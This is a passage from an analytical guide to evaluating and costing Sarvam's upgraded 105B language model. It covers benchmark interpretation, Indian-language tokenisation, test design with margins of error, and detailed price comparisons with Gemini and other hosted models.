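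Either the November tests are harder or Sarvam ran the original with less favourable settings. Reasoning could account for part of the gap. In March, Sarvam let the model write up to 65,536 tokens in most tests and 32,768 in the agentic ones. A voice agent must reply almost immediately, so a test of conversational agents may allow little or no reasoning. The rise would then mainly reflect improvement in answering quickly.

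Improvement in Indian languages may also account for a good part of the rise. Sarvam's score for them went up by 49 points, which contributes 6.1 of the 31.3 points if it is one of the eight benchmarks, or 12.3 if the average weights the four skills equally. A company whose customers write only in English would see none of that gain.

Better formatting of tool calls could greatly increase the share of tasks a model completes, even if its judgement doesn't improve. Suppose a conversation needs ten tool calls and one malformed call ruins it. If 95% of calls are well formed, only 60% of conversations avoid a formatting error, compared with 95% of conversations if 99.5% of calls are well formed. A model that would solve 78% of tasks with perfect formatting would then go from solving about 47% to 74%. Customers would benefit from this, but less so if their software already repairs malformed calls.

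Another possibility is that Sarvam trained the model on tasks very like the tests. This need not involve cheating. The company used simulated environments to train the original model, and the code for τ² Bench is public, so any developer can build similar practice conversations without copying a test question. Such training may teach the model to handle customer service in general, or only the habits that work in a few simulated shops and airlines.

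Because the weights are open, outsiders could run experiments to distinguish between these explanations. A Hugging Face user has posted what appears to be a copy of the original, so testers can run both versions on the same machine. To measure the effect of formatting, they can run the original with software that forces every tool call into a valid form. If its score rises from the low 40s to the 60s, formatting explains much of the improvement between versions.

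A tester can check for overfitting to the tests by changing details that shouldn't matter, for example by replacing the airline with an electricity company, renaming the tools, and changing a seven-day limit to ten days. A model with the general skill should score almost as well as before. If the upgraded model loses 15 points where Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite loses 3, its training probably resembled the original tests too closely. Tasks written after 22 November also help to check for overfitting, since they can't have been in the training data.

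Results in unrelated areas would be the best evidence of a broader improvement. If the upgraded model also does much better on command-line work, where the original almost always failed, better training on customer-service tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For now, a mix of broader improvement and customer-service training seems most likely. Sarvam trains its models heavily on tool use, and reliable tool calling is one of the easier skills to improve through training because a program can check every attempt.

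### What the Pareto frontier depends on

Sarvam's Pareto claim depends on which rivals Sarvam includes and how it measures price. The table below lists the two real models, with scores and blended prices from Pratham's post, and two invented ones.

| Model | Average score | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B-1711 | 73.9 | $0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74.0 | $0.85 |
| Invented model A | 60.0 | $0.10 |
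| Invented model B | 76.0 | $0.14 |

Without model B, the other three models are all on the frontier. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is there only because it scores a tenth of a point higher than Sarvam's model, a difference that could be chance. Model A is much weaker than both, but it is the cheapest. Adding model B pushes both Sarvam's and Google's models off the frontier, because B is more accurate and cheaper than either. The reliability of Sarvam's claim therefore depends on how thoroughly it searched for models like B.

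The cheapest model in any comparison is always on the price-performance frontier, even if it scores worst. In August, before the upgrade, the headline of Business Today's *The Cheapest AI in the World Is Indian* (2026) also called that AI the weakest, and a model that fits both descriptions would still be on the frontier.

Sarvam also sells access to GLM 5.3 Flash, a Chinese model on Token Factory, and in its changelog recommends it to customers who want the lowest price per token. That recommendation may compare only other companies' models. If it also covers the 105B, GLM 5.3 Flash is cheaper, and a score of 73.9 or more on the same eight tests would push Sarvam's model off the frontier.

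The choice of price measure can also change the ranking. Sarvam's blended price matches a mix of three input tokens to one output token. Artificial Analysis uses seven cached input tokens, two new input tokens and one output token. Cached input is text that the service has recently processed and charges less to read again. A hypothetical rival that charges ₹9 per million tokens for input, ₹3 for cached input and ₹20 for output would be cheaper than Sarvam's model on the first measure, at ₹11.75 against ₹13.75, but more expensive on the second, at ₹5.90 against ₹4.68.

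Neither measure accounts for how many tokens a model uses to finish a task, so cost per completed task is a better measure for a buyer. At the prices in the table, Sarvam's model stays cheaper than Google's unless it uses more than 5.7 times as many tokens. That is unlikely in a conversation where both models read the same rules and history, but more likely when one model writes long reasoning and the other doesn't.

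Some frontiers don't involve price. In November, Artificial Analysis put Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, on the frontier of intelligence against active parameters. A claim that a model is on the frontier means little unless it specifies the tests, the rival models and what intelligence is plotted against, such as price or active parameters.

### How to run a comparison

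A company can learn more from testing the models on a few hundred of its own tasks than from the published average. The steps below are written for a customer-service agent, but they also work for other uses.

1. Collect about 250 real requests, with personal details removed. Keep the mix of languages, subjects and difficulty that customers actually produce, and include requests that the agent should refuse or pass to a person. Use 50 to adjust the prompts and keep the other 200 unseen until the final test.

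2. Choose the rivals. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is the obvious one, along with whatever system the company uses now. Sarvam's service also offers DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and, on request, Qwen 3.8 27B, so an open-weight rival is easy to add. Spend the same effort on each model's prompt, because a prompt written for one model can handicap another.

3. Fix the settings and write them down. On Sarvam's service, the main model reasons at a low level by default, with a temperature of 1.0. (Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.) With reasoning off, the default is 0.6. Test both modes if speed matters, and test the conversational variant separately.

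4. Set the output limit explicitly. According to the documentation by Sarvam AI, one of the service's request formats allows only 2,048 tokens if the developer sets no limit, and reasoning counts towards them. The model can use them all before it writes a visible answer, which a careless test would record as a failure. The cheapest account tier allows at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than Sarvam allowed in the March tests.

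5. Score the outcome, using a program wherever possible. It can check whether the agent changed the right booking, quoted the right balance or refused a forbidden request. For tone and clarity, ask two people who speak the customer's language to grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Count serious errors separately, since one wrong payment may matter more than ten clumsy sentences.

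6. Run every task at least three times on each model. Sarvam's service returns one answer per request, so each run needs its own request. Record the average, and also the share of tasks that a model gets right every time. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each task, it will get only about 51% of them right three times in a row. Complete all the runs within a few days and note the date, in case Sarvam changes the weights again.

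7. Work out the margin of error before choosing a winner. Compare the models task by task, because two models tend to fail on many of the same hard requests.

The calculation is short. For a single run of 200 tasks, count the tasks that only the first model got right (call this b) and the tasks that only the second got right (c). With n tasks in total, the difference in score is (b − c) ÷ n, and the 95% margin of error is approximately

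1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite alone succeeds on 26 tasks and Sarvam's model alone succeeds on 14, Gemini leads by 12 tasks, or 6 points, with a margin of error of about 6.1 points. That suggests a real difference but falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. Comparing only the two overall percentages would give a wider margin of error, close to 9 points.

If each model does the 200 tasks three times, the margin of error should be based on the 200 differences between the models' average results on each task. Treating the runs as 600 separate tasks would make the result look more certain than it is. Extra runs reduce the effect of randomness in a model's answers, but only more tasks can make the sample more representative of what customers ask. If the models disagree on a fifth of the tasks, a margin of error of 3 points requires about 850 tasks.

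Sarvam's model is so much cheaper that it can be worth choosing even if it is slightly less accurate than Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Before the test, the company choosing between them should decide how much accuracy it would give up for the saving, say 3 points. Sarvam's model then passes only if the margin of error rules out a larger loss. A tie with a margin of 6 points doesn't pass, because Sarvam's model could still be 6 points worse.

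## Testing the model in Indian languages

Language models usually do worse in Indian languages than in English, mainly because they have far less text to learn from. That text is also spread over a dozen scripts, so practice with Hindi's Devanagari letters helps little with Tamil or Odia. Many people also type their language in Latin letters, for which there is no standard spelling, and mix in English words. A customer asking a bank how much money is left in an account might send any of these messages:

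| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Hindi in its own script | मेरे खाते में कितने पैसे बचे हैं? |
| Romanised Hindi | Mere khaate mein kitne paise bache hain? |
| Hindi mixed with English | Mere account mein kitna balance bacha hai? |

Another customer would spell "khaate mein" as "khate me". A model trained on Hindi mostly from news sites and Wikipedia may interpret the first message correctly but make mistakes on the other two. It may also reply in Devanagari to someone who finds Latin letters easier to read.

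### How many tokens a word takes

Developers usually build a tokeniser's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, but a script that is rare in the sample may get no tokens of its own. The tokeniser then encodes each character byte by byte, which takes three tokens per character in most Indian scripts.

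Sarvam-M inherited its tokeniser from Mistral. Shravan (2026), in *BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, found no Odia tokens among the 131,072 in the tokeniser's vocabulary. A 37-character Odia sentence meaning "Odia is the official language of Odisha state" takes 99 tokens.

The usual measure of a tokeniser's efficiency is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Shravan measured it on 2,009 sentences from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations of the same text into many languages. The figures for Sarvam come from the 30B, but *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that the original 105B has the same tokeniser file. The upgraded model almost certainly kept it, because a new vocabulary would have required relearning the input and output tables.

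Fertility is a poor measure for comparing languages. Tamil often uses one word where English uses several, so a Tamil text has fewer words and more tokens in each. *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens (2026)* raises the same problem for Sanskrit, where long compounds reduce the word count and make tokenization look less efficient than it is. Arimbur and colleagues avoid this by dividing the number of tokens in a text by the number in its English translation. The last two columns below give their ratios, and the others give Shravan's fertility figures.

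| Language | Sarvam-105B | Gemma 3 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3 | Tokens relative to English, Sarvam-105B | Tokens relative to English, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hindi | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.64 | 4.75 | 1.31 | 1.57 |
| Bengali | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.33 | 7.10 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Marathi | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 6.70 | 1.39 | 1.82 |
| Telugu | 2.32 | 2.83 | 3.05 | 11.35 | 1.46 | 1.94 |
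| Tamil | 2.36 | 2.36 | 3.15 | 10.00 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Gujarati | 1.93 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 8.86 | 1.49 | 1.79 |
| Kannada | 2.56 | 3.26 | 3.30 | 11.84 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| Malayalam | 2.94 | 3.33 | 3.50 | 13.29 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Punjabi | 1.63 | 2.82 | 2.72 | 7.76 | 1.54 | 2.62 |
| Odia | 1.97 | 4.83 | 6.79 | 13.60 | 1.43 | 5.01 |
| Assamese | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.76 | 7.70 | 2.01 | 2.00 |

Sarvam's tokeniser has the lowest or joint lowest fertility for every Indian language in the table except Assamese. Its lead is modest in Hindi and very large in Odia. Across the 25 Indian language and script pairs that Arimbur and colleagues tested, its ratio to English ranges from 1.21 for Bengali to 2.50 for Meitei. For Santali, the ratio is 1.81 with Sarvam's tokeniser and 13.72 with GPT-4o's. Google has not published Gemini's tokeniser, so a buyer comparing Sarvam's model with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has to send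 both services the same messages and compare the token counts they report.

Sarvam's tokeniser looks oddly similar to that of Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model. Both vocabularies have about 262,000 tokens, and the fertility figures are identical to two decimals in English and five Indian languages, which would be unlikely if the tokenisers were built separately. Sarvam may have started from Google's vocabulary and swapped in tokens for Odia, Punjabi and other poorly served scripts, although CIOL reported that the company built its tokeniser from scratch. Shravan's Gemma figures could also contain an error. Comparing the two public vocabulary files would settle the question.

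Fertility determines how much text fits in the context window. At these rates, 128,000 tokens hold about 92,000 words of Hindi, 54,000 of Tamil or 65,000 of Odia. With gpt-oss-120b's tokeniser, the same number of tokens would hold only about 19,000 words of Odia.

The number of tokens also affects speed, because a model writes one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, a 60-word answer in Odia would take 1.2 seconds with Sarvam's tokeniser (118 tokens) and 4.1 seconds with gpt-oss-120b's (407 tokens). Someone on the phone would notice the difference. If the model reasons in English before it answers, the reasoning takes as long as it would for an English question.

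Some developers learned to romanise text to save tokens, but with Sarvam's model romanised text takes more tokens than native script. In a test on Wikipedia text that native speakers had typed out in Latin letters, Arimbur and colleagues found that the romanised version took 23% more tokens in Hindi and 36% more in Tamil. With GPT-4's older tokeniser, romanising Hindi cut the count by 60%.

Sarvam's large Indian vocabulary makes its tokeniser less efficient on code and maths problems, for which Shravan's own tokeniser, half the size, needs 13–21% fewer tokens. Sarvam's lead over other Indian developers may also be small. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model (2026)* reports an average fertility of 2.18 over eight languages for Evon v3.3, a model from the Indian company Gnani. Sarvam's average for the same languages is 2.15, though on different text.

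These figures don't measure how well a model understands a language. When Sarvam's tokeniser splits a Hindi word, only about a third of its cuts fall between meaningful parts, such as a stem and its ending, and the other tokenisers tested did worse.

### Ten languages or 22

Sarvam AI's documentation lists English and the "10 most-spoken Indian languages", each in native script, romanised or mixed with English. The company's model card for the original model claims state-of-the-art performance for its size across 22 Indian languages. The tokeniser covers all 22, and Sarvam used them in its March test, but it concentrated its training on the 10.

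It is safer to plan for ten languages. The tokeniser's coverage of the other 12 is not evidence that the model writes them well, because a tokeniser can cut Santali, for example, into sensible pieces even if the model has seen very little of it.

The documentation doesn't name the ten languages. Ranked by number of speakers in the 2011 census, they would include Urdu and narrowly exclude Punjabi. But the tokeniser of Sarvam's 2024 model, Sarvam-1, needs 1.25 times as many tokens for Punjabi as for English, and 7.41 times as many for Urdu. This suggests that Sarvam was then working on Punjabi and not Urdu. A company that needs either language should ask Sarvam or run its own test.

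### The 90% win rate

Sarvam AI built its own benchmark for the original model. The company says it began with 110 English prompts: 50 for general chat and 20 each for science and engineering, mathematics, and coding. It had each prompt translated into the 22 languages, in both native and Latin script, for a total of 4,840 prompts. It then used Google's Gemini 3 to compare pairs of answers on fluency, correct language and script, usefulness, and verbosity, with English answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 as a reference for usefulness. Sarvam-105B won 90% of comparisons on average across the four qualities, and 84% on science, mathematics, and coding.

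*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models (2026)* calls Sarvam's Indian-language benchmark IndiVibe and classifies it as a test of human preference. If this is the benchmark in Sarvam's post, that classification is wrong because a model did the judging.

A win rate depends heavily on the opponents, and Sarvam does not name them in the text of its post. The smaller Sarvam-30B is clearly weaker than the 105B in Sarvam's other tests, but its win rate on science, mathematics and coding was higher, at 87% compared with 84%, probably because it was compared with weaker models.

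The result also doesn't show how good the winning answers were. If two models both write barely readable Santali, one of them still wins. Averaging over four qualities can hide a weakness too. A model that won 98% of comparisons on each of fluency, script and verbosity but only 66% on usefulness would average 90%.

The 4,840 prompts are versions of only 110 questions. If versions of the same question tend to give the same result, the margin of error is closer to 6 points than to the 1 point expected from 4,840 separate questions. The questions were also originally in English, so they may miss much of what people in India ask.

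Besides favouring long answers, model judges tend to favour the answer presented first and writing that resembles their own. Scoring verbosity separately may reduce the bias towards length. Gemini 3 may also miss stilted phrasing in languages it handles poorly. If a model applied the rubrics in Sarvam's reinforcement learning, Sarvam-105B may partly have learned to produce answers that model judges favour.

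Sarvam published the prompts and the evaluation data, so outsiders can repeat the test with another judge and with the answers in reverse order. They should also ask native speakers to regrade a sample in each language. If the speakers agreed with Gemini 3 on 85% of Hindi pairs but only 55% of Santali pairs, the Santali results would be little better than chance.

### The rise from 30.1 to 79.1

The test behind the upgrade's language score is unclear. 葉 calls it only an index of local-language ability, without naming it.

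My best guess would be that both figures are win rates against one fixed rival, much stronger than those the original faced in March.

That would explain how a model that won 90% of comparisons in March could score 30.1 in November. The odds of winning rose from 0.43 to 3.8 with the upgrade, a nearly ninefold increase. If the guess is right, the upgraded model should beat the original in about 90% of direct comparisons under the rating model used in chess. Anyone with both sets of weights can test this on Sarvam's published prompts. A result near 60% would mean that the guess is wrong or that the improvement is much narrower than the scores suggest.

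If the score is instead the share of tasks completed correctly, the original model failed seven in ten of them. Sarvam's 90% would then mostly reflect how badly its rivals did.

### What independent tests found

Independent researchers have so far tested earlier Sarvam models. Their results can't grade the upgrade, but they show where to look for weaknesses.

*IndicDBBench (2026)* tests whether a model can turn a question into a database query that returns the right result. On a sample of 500 tasks, Sarvam-105B succeeded on 20.0% in English and on an average of 13.0% in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. The drop of 7.0 points is close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (6.5) and far smaller than that of Google's Gemma 3 27B (18.6). But Sarvam-105B's English score was already low, so it lost about a third of its accuracy despite being trained for Indian languages.

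Factual knowledge looks like a bigger problem. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2 (2026)*, Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam-30B in all ten languages tested. It led by 13.5 points in English and by 28.3 in Hindi, where Sarvam-30B scored about 39%. The judge, Gemma 3 12B, belongs to the same family as Gemma 4 31B, which may have widened the gap, but probably not by 28 points. The larger 105B should answer factual questions better than the 30B, but Gemma 4 31B is still worth including in any test. According to Kanchwala, it appears in the comparison that accompanied the upgrade.

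*IndicTalk (2026)* reports 509 votes by human annotators, who compared summaries in English, Gujarati, Hindi and Tamil without knowing which model had written them. Sarvam-M came first, but it was up against Llama 7B and Gemma 7B, which are much smaller and older, so the ranking is less useful to a buyer than the method.

Indian developers have no common benchmark, so their published scores rarely allow a direct comparison. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs (2026)* may help, because its evaluation suite runs every model through the same software and its tests are public. The comparison includes a version labelled "sarvam-105b-1026", along with Gemma 4 31B and several Nvidia Nemotron models. The label may refer to October 2026, which would make this a different version from both the original and the upgrade.

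### A test plan for Hindi

A useful test separates trouble with Hindi from trouble with the task. It could start with 60 requests: 30 that need a tool call, 15 about local facts and 15 ordinary conversations, such as a complaint about a late delivery. Native speakers would write each one in Devanagari, romanised Hindi, mixed Hindi and English, and plain English, giving 240 messages. They would write as they do on their own phones, without correcting each other's spelling. If the model fails a request in English too, Hindi isn't the main problem.

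A program should check the exact values that the model passes in its tool calls, especially names, dates and amounts, because a wrong one is easy to miss when the reply is fluent.

| In the message | Correct reading | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| dhai hazaar | 2,500 | 2,000 |
| dedh lakh | 150,000, written 1,50,000 in India | 100,000 or 1,500,000 |
| kal | Yesterday or tomorrow, depending on the verb | The wrong day |
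| 05/12 | 5 December | 12 May |
| Laxmi Srivastav, where the record has Lakshmi Shrivastava | The existing customer, once the caller confirms | A new or different customer |

The local facts should be ones that customers will ask about, such as the documents they need for a ration card in Bihar or the bank holidays in their state. It helps to write down the correct answers and their official sources beforehand. It also helps to include three or four questions about government schemes that don't exist, which the model should say it doesn't know of.

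The two people who grade the replies blind should be native speakers, ideally from different regions. They should judge separately whether the reply is correct, whether it uses the customer's script, and whether a polite person would phrase it that way. Hindi has several words for "you", and a bank that addresses a customer as "tum" instead of "aap" sounds rude. A third speaker can settle disagreements. If the first two disagree on more than a fifth of the replies, the grading instructions need revising.

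The margin-of-error formula for comparing two models also works for comparing two forms of the same request. If nine of the 60 requests fail only when romanised and two fail only in Devanagari, the model does 11.7 points worse on romanised Hindi, with a margin of about 10.4 points, so the weakness is probably real. The company could convert romanised messages to Devanagari before they reach the model, which should also save tokens. It would then need to rerun the 60 romanised requests with the converter, because conversion can introduce mistakes, especially in names.

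## Working out what the model costs

Per million tokens, Sarvam charges ₹10 for input, ₹0.25 for cached input and ₹25 for output, according to its *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*. These introductory rates run to the end of 2026 and exclude GST, India's sales tax, which is normally 18% on such services. The main model and the conversational variant cost the same.

Input is everything an application sends with a request. The model retains nothing between requests, so the application has to resend its instructions, its tool descriptions and the whole conversation each time.

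The cached rate applies to recently processed text, which on most services must match an earlier request exactly from the first token. Including a customer's name or the current time at the top of the instructions can therefore cause the prompt to be billed as ordinary input, at 40 times the cached rate.

Output is everything the model writes, including tool calls. It costs more than input because the model can process many input tokens at once but writes only one token at a time. Reasoning tokens, which Sarvam AI's main model writes by default, are also billed as output.

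### The blended price

Sarvam advertises a blended price of ₹13.75 per million tokens. It assumes three input tokens for every output token, and no caching:

(3 × ₹10 + ₹25) ÷ 4 = ₹13.75

The rupee's last close before the release was 92.62 to the dollar, according to Rao (2026) in *Rupee today, November 22*. The Pioneer's *Rupee settles above 93 level after 7 months on FII flows* gives a provisional close of 92.67. At either rate, ₹13.75 is about $0.15.

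For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google Cloud lists $0.30 for input, $0.03 for cached input and $2.50 for output, which also includes reasoning. The same mix gives:

(3 × $0.30 + $2.50) ÷ 4 = $0.85

The $0.85 figure in press reports is therefore correct, and so is Sarvam's claim to charge less than a fifth of Google's price. But the gap varies widely by token type.

| Per million tokens | Sarvam-105B-1711 | In dollars | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini's price relative to Sarvam's |
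|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | ₹10 | $0.108 | $0.30 | 2.8 times |
| Cached input | ₹0.25 | $0.0027 | $0.03 | 11.1 times |
| Output | ₹25 | $0.27 | $2.50 | 9.3 times |
| Blended, 3 to 1 | ₹13.75 | $0.148 | $0.85 | 5.7 times |

A program that summarises long documents might read 20 tokens for each one it writes. Without caching, Gemini would cost 3.5 times as much as Sarvam's model for that work. Gemini would cost 7.4 times as much for a program that writes as many tokens as it reads.

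Some coverage of the launch confused two of these prices. Kanchwala reports that Pratham's post on X converts the ₹25 output price to about $0.15, but the correct conversion is $0.27, and $0.15 is the blended price. The comparison with Gemini's $0.85 is still valid because $0.15 and $0.85 are both blended prices. However, anyone who budgets $0.15 per million output tokens will have little more than half of what they need.

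The headline comparison leaves out Google's half-price rate for batch and "flex" requests, which suit work that can wait. That rate lowers Gemini's blended price to about $0.43, or 2.9 times Sarvam's. Sarvam's price page lists no such discount for the 105B. However, Google Cloud charges 10% more for Gemini through its non-global endpoints, which a company may need if it wants to control where Google processes its data.

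Google's free tier for Gemini can cover a small trial, but Google uses the content to improve its products, so the tier is a poor choice for real customer data. Sarvam gives each new verified user ₹100 of credit, enough for about 7 million tokens at the blended price.

### How the price has changed

Three dated copies of Sarvam's price pages show how much the rates have changed. The July rates come from Sarvam AI's *Pricing*, and the second set comes from an earlier copy of its *Pricing, Credits & Rate Limits*.

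| Date of the copy | Input | Cached input | Output | Blended, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 July 2026 | ₹4 | ₹2.50 | ₹16 | ₹7.00 |
| 24 November 2026 | ₹15 | ₹5 | ₹60 | ₹26.25 |
| 26 November 2026 | ₹10 | ₹0.25 | ₹25 | ₹13.75 |

The second copy dates from two days after Sarvam announced the ₹25 output price, so Sarvam probably hadn't updated the page yet. The copy already lists Token Factory's models, which suggests that the ₹15 and ₹60 rates were in force around that service's launch on 16 November. It isn't clear when between July and November Sarvam raised its prices.

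The present blended price is 48% below the second list's but nearly double July's. Neither change matches the announced cut, which Faisal reports as two-thirds and 葉 gives as a drop from $0.44 to $0.15. At the November exchange rate, $0.44 is about ₹40.75, while the second list's blended price is ₹26.25, or $0.28.

Sarvam may have had higher list prices at some point between July and November, or it may have measured the cut against a regular price it never charged. Tripling every current rate (to ₹30 for input and ₹75 for output) would give a blended price of ₹41.25, close to the figure in the announcement. Sarvam may also have used a different mix of tokens for the old price. Three parts input to four parts output at the second list's rates gives almost exactly $0.44, but comparing that with a new price based on three parts to one would be misleading. There is little evidence for any of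 these explanations, and 48% is the only recent cut a buyer can check.

The price of cached input has changed the most. It is now a twentieth of the rate on the second list and a tenth of the July rate, so an application that resends a lot of text can be cheaper to run than it was in July, even though the blended price has nearly doubled.

### A bill for a customer-service agent

Suppose a company's support agent has a 6,000-token prompt containing its rules and tool descriptions. A typical conversation takes ten requests. Each request adds 200 tokens, such as a customer's message or the result of a tool call, and the model writes 100 tokens in response, without reasoning.

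The first request sends the 6,000-token prompt, which is already cached from other customers' conversations. Each later request resends 300 more tokens than the one before (the previous 200 new tokens and the 100-token response), so the tenth resends 8,700. The ten requests use a total of 73,500 cached tokens. The bill below is for 100,000 conversations a month.

| Charge | Tokens per conversation | Millions per month | Sarvam-105B-1711 | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
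|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 2,000 | 200 | ₹2,000 | $60.00 |
| Cached input | 73,500 | 7,350 | ₹1,837.50 | $220.50 |
| Output | 1,000 | 100 | ₹2,500 | $250.00 |
| **Total** | **76,500** | **7,650** | **₹6,337.50** | **$530.50 (about ₹49,100)** |

Sarvam's model costs about 6 paise per conversation. The same work would have cost ₹20,775 a month at July's rates, over three times the current cost. Gemini costs 7.8 times as much as Sarvam's model. Google also charges $1.00 per million tokens per hour to store cached text, but caching this prompt all month would add only about $4.

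The saving depends almost entirely on the cache. If a tenth of the re-sent text misses it, Sarvam's bill more than doubles to about ₹13,500, and Gemini with the same miss rate costs 5 times as much. With no caching at all, Sarvam's bill is ₹78,000, well above Gemini's bill with caching. Before comparing prices, a developer should check how many cached tokens each service reports for real conversations, and put any text that changes between requests at the end of the prompt.

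For a voice agent, the choice of language model hardly affects the total. Sarvam charges pay-as-you-go customers ₹0.49 a minute for speech-to-text and ₹2 per thousand characters for Bulbul v4 Flash, its cheaper text-to-speech model. If the conversation above is a three-minute call in which the agent speaks 1,500 characters, the bill per call looks like this:

| Part of the call | Rates of 24 November | Present rates |
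|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text, 3 minutes | ₹1.47 | ₹1.47 |
| Text-to-speech, 1,500 characters | ₹1.50 | ₹3.00 |
| Sarvam-105B | ₹0.46 | ₹0.06 |
| **Total** | **₹3.43** | **₹4.53** |

The call now costs 32% more because Sarvam doubled the price of Bulbul v4 Flash between the two copies of the page. Using Gemini as the language model would add about 43 paise, or 9%, to the current total. With a difference that small, a company might reasonably choose whichever model handles its calls better.

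### A bill for a reasoning task

The second example is a program that checks insurance claims. For each claim, it sends 4,000 tokens of new text, and the model writes 9,000 tokens of reasoning and a 1,000-token report. With 10,000 claims a month, that makes 40 million input tokens and 100 million output tokens:

- Sarvam-105B-1711: 40 × ₹10 + 100 × ₹25 = ₹2,900
- Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite: 40 × $0.30 + 100 × $2.50 = $262, or about ₹24,300

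Reasoning makes Sarvam's bill about four and a half times the ₹650 that the visible reports alone would cost.

Gemini costs 8.4 times as much here, but only if both models write the same amount. One may need far less reasoning than the other for the same claim. The next table keeps Sarvam's output at 10,000 tokens per claim and varies Gemini's.

| Gemini's output per claim | Gemini's monthly bill | Relative to Sarvam's ₹2,900 |
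|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | ₹24,266 | 8.4 times |
| 4,000 tokens | ₹10,373 | 3.6 times |
| 1,000 tokens, with no reasoning | ₹3,427 | 1.2 times |

In the last case, the two models would cost the same if Sarvam's model wrote about 12,100 tokens per claim. Google's half-price batch service would make Gemini clearly cheaper, at about ₹1,700.

### Monthly fees

Sarvam's token prices are the same on every plan, but the plans have different usage limits. The claims program wouldn't work on the free-to-join pay-as-you-go plan, which limits an answer to 4,096 tokens including reasoning. The Pro plan raises the limit to 16,384 and costs ₹9,999 a month, more than three times the program's token charges.

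The support agent could need Pro as well. Its million requests a month, spread over ten-hour days, average 56 a minute. The pay-as-you-go limit is 60, and a busy hour would exceed it.

With the full Pro fee added, the claims program costs ₹12,899 a month. Google's paid tier is pay-as-you-go and has no such fee, so Gemini would be cheaper below about 4,700 claims a month, assuming equal output. The real threshold may be lower because Sarvam's higher plans include bonus credits. On the Business plan, the credits equal the whole ₹199,999 fee, so the fee is effectively an advance payment. The page doesn't give the credit amount for Pro, so it's worth asking about before signing up.

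### Other models on the same service

The table shows the same two bills at Token Factory's rates for the other companies' models, without monthly fees. It uses the same number of tokens for every model, which is a rough assumption, especially for text in Indian languages.

| Model | Input / cached / output, per million tokens | Blended, 3 to 1 | Support agent, per month | Claims program, per month |
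|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-105B-1711 | ₹10 / ₹0.25 / ₹25 | ₹13.75 | ₹6,338 | ₹2,900 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | ₹13.50 / ₹2.50 / ₹45 | ₹21.38 | ₹25,575 | ₹5,040 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | ₹14 / ₹0.25 / ₹55 | ₹24.25 | ₹10,138 | ₹6,060 |
| Gemma 4 31B | ₹35 / ₹10 / ₹90 | ₹48.75 | ₹89,500 | ₹10,400 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | ₹18 / ₹5 / ₹230 | ₹71.00 | ₹63,350 | ₹23,720 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | ₹115 / ₹4 / ₹350 | ₹173.75 | ₹87,400 | ₹39,600 |
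| GLM-5.3 | ₹126 / ₹20 / ₹390 | ₹192.00 | ₹211,200 | ₹44,040 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | ₹200 / ₹20 / ₹950 | ₹387.50 | ₹282,000 | ₹103,000 |

Sarvam's model is the cheapest on both bills, but the next cheapest depends on the workload. GLM-5.3 Flash has a lower blended price than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but it costs two and a half times as much for the support agent because its cached input costs ten times as much. DeepSeek also offers an "interactive" version of V4.1 Flash on the service at nearly twice the price.

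The changelog's advice to choose GLM-5.3 Flash for the lowest price per token makes sense under the earlier price list, when that model was cheaper than the 105B on all three charges. At current rates it is more expensive on all three, so it can't displace Sarvam's model from the frontier of accuracy and price, however well it scores.

Sarvam's Prism is even cheaper for some jobs. It costs ₹4 per million input tokens, and output is free. Routing a 1,000-token complaint to the right department costs 0.4 paise with Prism and at least 1 paisa with the 105B if none of the text is cached.

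### When the introductory rate ends

Sarvam's price page gives no rates for 2027. The company could keep its current rates, return to the earlier list or set new rates. The table shows how much Gemini would cost relative to Sarvam's model if Sarvam returned to the rates on the 24 November copy and Google kept its rates the same.

| Work | Present rates | Rates of 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| Blended, 3 to 1 | 5.7 times | 3.0 times |
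| Support agent, with caching | 7.8 times | 1.1 times |
| Support agent, no caching | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| Claims program, equal output | 8.4 times | 3.7 times |
| Claims program, Gemini without reasoning | 1.2 times | 0.5 times |

The support agent would be affected most. Its monthly bill would rise from about ₹6,300 to ₹45,750, and Sarvam would lose nearly all of its price advantage over Gemini for this workload. If the regular price turned out to be the $0.44 in the announcement, Gemini's blended price would be only 1.9 times Sarvam's.

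A company planning to use the service beyond December should ask Sarvam for its 2027 rates in writing, especially for cached input. Without them, it is safer to budget using the 24 November price list. At those rates, GLM-5.3 Flash would again be cheaper than the 105B. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash may also become more expensive, since its introductory price ends at the same time. Running the downloaded weights would avoid Sarvam's token charges, but the company would have to pay for hardware and use it enough to justify the cost.

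## Calling the model through Sarvam's service

A program uses the hosted model by sending requests over the internet to Sarvam's API (application programming interface). Each request contains a model ID, the name that determines which model answers. The 105B has two IDs:

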